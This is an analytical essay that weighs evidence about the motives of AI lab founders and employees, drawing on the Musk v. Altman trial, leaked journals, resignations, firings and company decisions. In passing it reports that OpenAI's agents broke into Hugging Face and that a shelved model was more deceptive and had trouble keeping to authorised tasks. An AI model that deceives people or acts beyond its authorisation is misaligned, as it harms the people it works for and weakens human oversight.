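The jury made no finding about anyone's motives, and the judge made none either when she sent the case to trial in January. She decided only that Musk had enough evidence for a jury to weigh, not that he was right.

### The early years, in public and in private

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that donors had committed $1 billion. Three weeks earlier, Musk had emailed Brockman and Altman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. In its request for the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said donors gave about $133 million between 2016 and 2020. The founders chose the $1 billion figure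 partly for effect, but Musk was very rich and had promised in writing to make up the difference, so the announcement wasn't a lie unless he never meant to pay.

OpenAI said in its founding certificate that it would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

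That March, Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The draft matches what the founders had told each other about their plans, but it leaves out recruitment, the reason for sharing research that served OpenAI itself.

They also expressed their fear of Google both publicly and privately. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wrote this while approving higher pay for recruits, to colleagues who didn't need persuading. So the fear was probably real, though he plainly also hated the thought of losing.

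The gap between private and public words was widest in 2017. OpenAI's filing for that year still said its work was free from any need to generate a financial return, while its founders were privately negotiating over a for-profit company. After the talks broke down in September, Musk warned that he would stop giving money unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

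### Brockman's journal

Brockman was less sure in his journal. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a September 2017 entry that the judge had cited: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". The line after an ellipsis, which Musk's lawyers made famous, is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

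Brockman wrote a longer entry on 6 November, after a meeting with Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints much of it. Brockman didn't want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a company that has shareholders but also a public purpose.) He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". He predicted that if they went ahead without Musk, Musk's story would "correctly" be that they hadn't been honest with him. Further down he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Roytburg reports that Brockman wrote days later that "It would be nice to be making the billions".

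Brockman testified that the question about $1 billion was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. He said he would have been happy either accepting Musk's terms or parting ways with him. He also testified that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. He said the mission had always been his main motivation and money came second, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). His stake, for which he paid nothing, is now worth nearly $30 billion. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, Brockman conceded that he had not.

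This explanation is partly right. Brockman had worked for almost two years at a nonprofit that had no shares of its own to give him, so he probably didn't join to make a fortune in OpenAI stock. But frustration explains the tone of his question better than its content. He could want a billion dollars without having a plan to get it, and he asked while weighing deals that would affect whether he got it. Under one proposal, he and Sutskever would each have owned 11% of the new company, which would have made him a billionaire once it was worth about $9 billion. Molo's question about the $29 billion is better evidence of what money means to Brockman now than of what motivated him in 2017.

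Sixteen months after the November entry, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm without Musk. By then he had left and, according to OpenAI, had encouraged the others to raise billions their own way. Musk calls what they did stealing a charity. The question the jury never answered is close to whether this was what Brockman had called morally bankrupt.

### Musk and control

In April 2016 Musk drafted a comment for a *New York Times* columnist, saying that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI because AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". But in 2017 he asked for control of OpenAI.

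OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares and full control, that he hoped to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. This is his opponents' account, and the emails are firmer evidence. In them, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had written that he would have control at first but that this would quickly change. Brockman told the jury that when the others refused, Musk stormed around the table and seemed about to hit him.

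The same two men wrote to Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" At the trial, Altman said the founders had believed that nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". That is consistent with refusing Musk, but Altman and Musk had both wanted the top job.

Musk's motives for suing are mixed too. He asked for no damages for himself, which fits his claim to be defending a charity, but he also runs a competitor that would gain if OpenAI lost its leaders. Two days before the trial, he contacted Brockman to see if he was interested in settling, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk wrote back that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The judge kept that message from the jury because OpenAI's lawyers had raised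 it too late. It shows that Musk was angry and wanted them to suffer, but he might also have wanted that if he sincerely believed they had stolen a charity.

### What a private record can prove

Both sides chose excerpts to help their case. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes of that call, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that is also a company with shareholders. He adds that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", which could mean that he wanted to do right or only to appear to. OpenAI was justified in publishing the context, but it left out part of the November entry, marking the omission, and its post doesn't mention the question about $1 billion.

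Suppose two founders each write 300 journal entries in a year. One mentions getting rich in three of them and the other in 150. An opposing lawyer who shows a jury the three greediest lines from each journal will make them look the same. The excerpts show that both founders thought about money, but not how much it mattered to them.

A private record is better evidence of what someone knew. Brockman wrote that a promise to Musk could turn out to be a lie. Writing that even once shows that he understood the problem, but not that he lied. OpenAI says he and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms because of this problem, so they never made the commitment he was worried about.

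Brockman described his journal as deeply personal writing that he never meant to publish, so he had little reason to pose in it. An entry is therefore good evidence that he had a particular motive. But he may have been venting, so it is poor evidence that the motive determined his decisions.

With those limits, the November entry still counts against some explanations:

- Indifference: someone who cared about nobody else would not have worried, in private, about wronging Musk. But Brockman's scruple concerned a colleague he knew well. The published parts don't discuss what AGI might do to everyone else, so he could still have been indifferent to that.
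- Money: OpenAI quotes his ranking of the options. A B-corp with suitable control came first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do "our own thing" last. If he had wanted only to be rich, he would hardly have preferred a nonprofit, in which he could own nothing, to a company of his own.
- Status: the entry supports this one. If they managed to raise the money, he wrote, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him", and at something Musk was great at.
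- Ideology: this fits too. Brockman took it for granted that AGI was worth raising billions for. He even tested Musk's sincerity by asking what Musk would give up. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, why wouldn't he spend his Mars money on it?

So the entry shows that he had some conscience and wanted something besides money, which few of OpenAI's critics would dispute. We can't tell from it how much belief, pride and the hope of a fortune each motivated him, because raising billions for OpenAI would have satisfied all three.

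### The portraits

Journalists have tried to fill such gaps by talking to people who know the leaders. Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) covers Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarises Roose's view of them from the book and his interviews, and calls them the survivalist, the seller and the scientist. None of the three comes across as motivated mainly by money.

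In this account, Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Szilard thought America had to build the atomic bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. He drafted the letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project, and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, and used to give every new employee a history of the bomb.

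Altman has compared himself to Oppenheimer and, in 2015, asked Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI. Both men therefore had a story in which good people must build the technology first, and each could cast the other's company as the danger. The comparison is less flattering than it looks, because Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb and Szilard could not stop the Americans from using theirs.

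Amodei's private conduct fits his public fears. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates a long profile from The Information that draws on investors, employees and former colleagues. People recalled that at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, handed them out on paper, and refused to visit China for fear of kidnapping. In November 2017, the month of Brockman's long entry, he told a national security audience in Washington that new AI systems might act too fast for people to supervise. He did not yet have a company of his own to advertise. But seven people who had worked with him also said that he kept seeking more control over the technology, and his teams hid much of their code and discussion from other staff. Either fear or a liking for control could explain this behavior.

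The sources for the profile have interests of their own. One investor called Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive, though Amodei has criticised quasi-religious thinking about AI. Another investor, before investing, listed as a risk that Amodei didn't really care about making money. Investors would like him to care more, so this is a complaint, which makes it more credible. Brad Carson, who finds Amodei principled and not at all cynical, runs a political group that Anthropic funds. Bill Gurley, who thinks Amodei's noble mission is an excuse for rules that would protect Anthropic, is a venture capitalist with no stake in the company.

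For a *New Yorker* profile of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to Altman more than a dozen times and to more than 100 people close to him. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow says that most of their sources felt they couldn't trust him to tell the truth, even about small things. Colleagues recalled that he claimed to be a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. Marantz says that in early 2026, while Altman was publicly backing Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, he was privately negotiating to take over the contract.

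Roose also portrays Altman as telling different people different things. Brockman and Sutskever made a milder criticism in a 2017 email, writing that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. The portraits are less independent than they look, because the same few former colleagues keep reappearing in them. Fortune (2025) lists Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati, and Dario and Daniela Amodei among those who have doubted Altman. All four went on to found competing companies. Still, Sutskever and Murati voiced their doubts in 2023, while they worked for him and had no rival product to sell. Farrow and Marantz also interviewed Altman's defenders.

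Altman rejects the charge. When asked at the trial whether he was trustworthy, he said, "I believe so". He also said he was sure there had been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He told Farrow and Marantz that he had been a people pleaser and had changed. Farrow, who spent a year on the story, leans towards this explanation over the more sinister ones.

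If Altman tends to tell people what they want to hear, his private messages are hardly better evidence of what he believes than his speeches. Marantz points out that the researchers OpenAI most needed were among those most frightened of AI, so Altman had to convince them that he was frightened too. Musk was also afraid of AI, and Altman's 2015 email to him may mainly show that Altman knew what Musk wanted to hear. That objection at least doesn't apply to what Altman wrote publicly earlier that year, when he called superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity.

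Hassabis gets the gentlest treatment. VandeHei describes him as a scientist who expected AI to come from a laboratory overseen by scientists and world leaders, and who now has to compete in a race he never wanted. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography draws on conversations with Hassabis, gives a similar account. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby says that Hassabis met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on safety and has long wanted an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to oversee AI. Mallaby thinks people who fear AI and build it anyway are an "enlarged version of all of us", since everyone accepts some risk from technology.

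That is generous, because most people who accept a risk from technology aren't imposing it on billions of others. Hassabis also has something to gain from the portrait, since a reluctant scientist is easier to forgive than an ambitious one. VandeHei thinks Hassabis is also trying to recapture lost glory. But Hassabis's own remarks at Davos suggest that his reluctance isn't only a biographer's impression.

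## What they have done when it cost them

Hassabis gives up nothing by saying that he never wanted a race. An act that requires a sacrifice is often better evidence of a motive than a remark, but only if someone without the motive would refuse to make that sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence worked out this logic in 1973 for job applicants who use a degree to show their ability. The degree is good evidence only if less able people would find it too much trouble to get one.

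Suppose Ines and Marek are both considering resigning in public. Ines is frightened of AI and would give up as much as $3 million to warn people. Marek doesn't care about AI's consequences, but he would give up $100,000 because he would enjoy the attention.

- If resigning costs $50,000, both of them may do it, and we learn nothing about who is worried.
- If it costs $1 million, only Ines will do it.
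- If it costs $5 million, neither will, and Ines's silence doesn't mean that she isn't worried.

The relevant loss is the one they expected when they decided, even if they later got the money back. They must also have chosen to accept it, since losing money by accident isn't generous.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused, and told *The New York Times* that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose them all.

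Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. FinGaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* recounts that after Vox exposed the agreements that May, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and the company said it would release former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Even if he saw only a 50% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, he accepted an expected loss of $850,000 to keep his right to speak.

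Few people would stake most of their savings on becoming famous as a critic, although he might have wanted that career and did become well known a year later for co-writing the forecast *AI 2027*. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, so he may also have cared less about savings he might not live to spend. That explanation works only if he meant what he said about the danger.

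### Jacob Coxon's two months

Anthropic asks some job candidates to imagine that their shares have become worthless. Coxon actually gave his up by resigning after four months, when employees must stay for six before they own any shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. His decision not to wait another two months is stronger evidence of his motives than the loss of future pay, which anyone who leaves a job gives up.

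The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been, hypothetically, $4 million over four years, those two months would have brought him $500,000. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he sticks to it, that could cost him far more than the shares, because he is 27 and has trained frontier models.

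Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer, so he could afford the loss better than most people. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he meant to help OpenAI by hurting Anthropic. He doesn't seem to have been settling a score either. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so. Attention is harder to rule out as a motive. His post had more than 115 million views within days, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. He could have expected some attention, though hardly that much, but he would also have had it if he had waited two months and kept the shares he gave up.

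Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, the head of the relevant team, added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few companies would welcome such a statement two months before selling shares to the public. But Hubinger kept his job, and had probably expected to, so his statement is better evidence of what Anthropic lets its staff say than of what he would sacrifice.

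### OpenAI's three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the week of 1 October 2026, though some reports date the dismissal to 9 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October and that OpenAI commented that day. The researchers published a letter on 8 October. OpenAI said in a statement the next day that it had parted ways with them "last week", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

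OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but hasn't published the details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give their account of the other two cases:

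- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

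All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

They lost some of the most sought-after jobs in the world, but not by choice. By their own account they thought they were following the rules, so they weren't knowingly risking their jobs for safety. Their conduct would be stronger evidence of conviction if OpenAI were right and they had broken the rules on purpose. They wrote the letter after they were dismissed, when they had reputations to defend.

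The dismissals also hurt OpenAI, which lost specialists it would struggle to replace and got a week of bad publicity. A company might accept that because the breach was serious, or because it wanted to discourage staff from working so closely with outsiders. The letter asks OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. If OpenAI quietly drops the promise, the researchers' explanation will seem much more plausible.

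### The letter of November 2023

After OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had said it would hire them all, so they risked a change of employer more than unemployment. The board gave way, so nobody had to leave.

Loyalty to Altman explains some of the signatures, but not all. Sutskever signed even though he had voted to fire Altman. Peer pressure probably explains others, since some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pushed to sign. When 90% of a company has signed, those who haven't are conspicuous and risk little by joining them.

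Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. For an employee with $2 million in shares to sell, signing was a way to protect that money. We could more easily separate the three explanations if we knew who signed first, and whether new employees with few shares signed as readily as the rest.

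Three senior researchers took a clearer risk, though all three could easily have found other work. Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor resigned within about a day of the firing, according to The Verge Today's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023), before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. Pachocki and Sidor had worked closely with Brockman, who had also just left, so friendship is a natural explanation.

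The letter's signers also complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". OpenAI had promised in its charter to help a careful rival finish first, so the board's remark wasn't absurd. Most of the staff evidently thought it was absurd, or that the mission depended on the company.

### A petition that the bosses signed

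In July 2026, the 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They didn't promise to slow anything themselves. Le Monde Informatique's *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course* later reported more than 1,200 signatories.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave up almost nothing by signing the petition to put the brakes on AI. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies' official accounts endorsed it, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). A junior employee could therefore have signed out of conviction or because the boss had.

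On the day the petition came out, Zuckerberg published an argument that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was the greater danger. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed anyway. Zhao would be very hard to replace, so he probably wasn't risking his job, but he publicly contradicted his chief executive, which nobody at Anthropic had to do. A signature from someone at Meta is therefore better evidence of concern than one from someone at Anthropic.

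The more than 1,000 people who signed were a small share of the workforce. According to Korbak and his co-authors, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had about 4,500 employees that spring, so no more than about 9% signed. The remaining signatories, roughly 780 people, worked at other companies. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about 15% of the 5,000 or more people Nolan reports there in November.

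Many employees work in sales, law or finance, so the share of researchers who signed was presumably higher. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the wording, wanted something stronger or never got round to signing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, though it was willing to do other military work. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

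The Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would frighten off other customers, and then did so. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing, but even a fraction of that amount would be far more than the contract was worth.

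The refusal was probably not a marketing move, though critics can call it one because Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days. To refuse for that reason, Anthropic's executives would have had to foresee the downloads and expect them to be worth more than the customers they might lose, even though most people who download a free app never pay for it.

Fear of losing staff is a better alternative explanation. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers later complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If the executives expected some of their best people to leave, refusing may have done the company less harm than agreeing. In that case, the refusal is better evidence of what the researchers cared about than of what the executives cared about.

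OpenAI took a Pentagon contract at the same time, so competition didn't settle the matter for either company.

### The model OpenAI held back

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

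OpenAI gave up whatever lead and sales the model would have brought before its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The loss was real, since rivals release models every few months, but it was short, and nobody outside the company can estimate its size. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, and another incident after the break-in at Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and new laws. It would be clearer that OpenAI cares about safety if it held back a model that only its own researchers feared and that customers would have loved.

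### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The group said the couple would give the same again in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the second donation didn't arrive in the first half of the year. In a June message to OpenAI's staff, Brockman said he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the group had become. He never announced the decision publicly.

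Brockman saved $25 million by cancelling, though people cite the cancellation as a concession to safety. If he gave anything up, it was political influence and perhaps some pride. Paying wouldn't have hurt him much either, since $25 million is less than 0.1% of his stake in OpenAI, the equivalent of under $170 for someone with $200,000.

He didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation, and the message could mean that he still agreed with the group but was tired of the arguments. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits pressure from the staff. A group of employees also said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival organisation, the Guardrails Alliance. Many of them could afford it, but it took some nerve to openly fund the opponents of a group their own president had paid for.

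Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes a federal law that would override the states' AI safety rules, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. That is more than Brockman has spent on the other side. Anthropic may be acting out of conviction, or it may want rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

### The founders' pledge

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is potentially worth tens of billions of dollars, by far the largest sum in any of these cases, but it costs the founders nothing until they pay it. Amodei gave no deadline, and there appears to be no public total of what they have given so far. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, and founders usually can't sell for some months after a listing, so it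 is too early to accuse them of stalling.

Even when the founders give what they pledged, the gift will be weak evidence against some motives. A founder with $10 billion who gives away $8 billion still has more than a family could easily spend. He also gains admiration, and he may still control the company. But someone who wanted as much money as possible wouldn't give away that much, and many billionaires don't. The founders could make the pledge more informative by publishing each year what they have given and to whom.

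### The cases compared

| Case | Price they faced | What they paid | Why someone less concerned about safety might do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About $1.7 million in shares | Nothing in the end | To build a career as a critic |
| Coxon | His first Anthropic shares and a career in AI | The shares; the career if he stays out | For attention, with OpenAI shares to fall back on |
| Three dismissed researchers | None that they knowingly accepted | Their jobs | They didn't choose to leave |
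| OpenAI staff letter | A move to Microsoft | Nothing | To protect a share sale or go along with colleagues |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Almost nothing, except at Meta | No known penalty | To agree with the boss |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A contract of up to $200 million, and other customers | Government business; other losses unclear | To keep staff or win customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | An October release | A short delay | To avoid selling a faulty product |
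| Brockman's second donation | Some political influence | He kept $25 million | To end a quarrel with staff |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth | No published total | For admiration, while staying very rich |

Kokotajlo and Coxon provide the best evidence, because each faced a large personal loss that he could have avoided by signing a form or waiting two months. Neither case shows that the people who stayed are less sincere. Among the companies' decisions, the Pentagon refusal is the hardest to explain by profit alone.

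### People we don't hear about

We know about these cases because somebody made them public, but most people who leave a lab don't explain why. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, a former head of its mission alignment team and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Any of them could have left in protest, for a better offer or because they were exhausted.

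A departure alone doesn't show why someone left. Fortune (2024) reported that after a wave of departures from OpenAI that year, Kokotajlo suspected many of his former colleagues shared his view that the company wasn't ready for AGI, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He knew them, but he had just left for that reason himself, which may have influenced his guess. Suppose 20 safety researchers leave a lab, eight of them over safety, and only two of those eight say so publicly. Counting only public protests would miss six people who left over safety, while treating every departure as a protest would wrongly include 12 who didn't.

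OpenAI dropped its demand that departing staff not criticise it, but former employee Jacob Hilton pointed out that people might still fear being fired or sued. Wang said her dismissal showed those still at OpenAI that they "could be next". A researcher whose visa depends on her job has more to lose than one with $10 million in the bank, so the people who speak out may simply be those who risk less by doing so.

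People who stay and say nothing are the hardest to judge. Ines might stay because she thinks she can catch a dangerous fault, while Marek might stay because he likes the work. If Ines hates the job and stays only to make the AI safer, she is making a sacrifice that outsiders won't see.

Some of the largest sacrifices may leave no record. A researcher who turns down millions of dollars from a lab because she thinks the work is wrong has no resignation to announce. The lab has little reason to mention her, and she may tell only her family.
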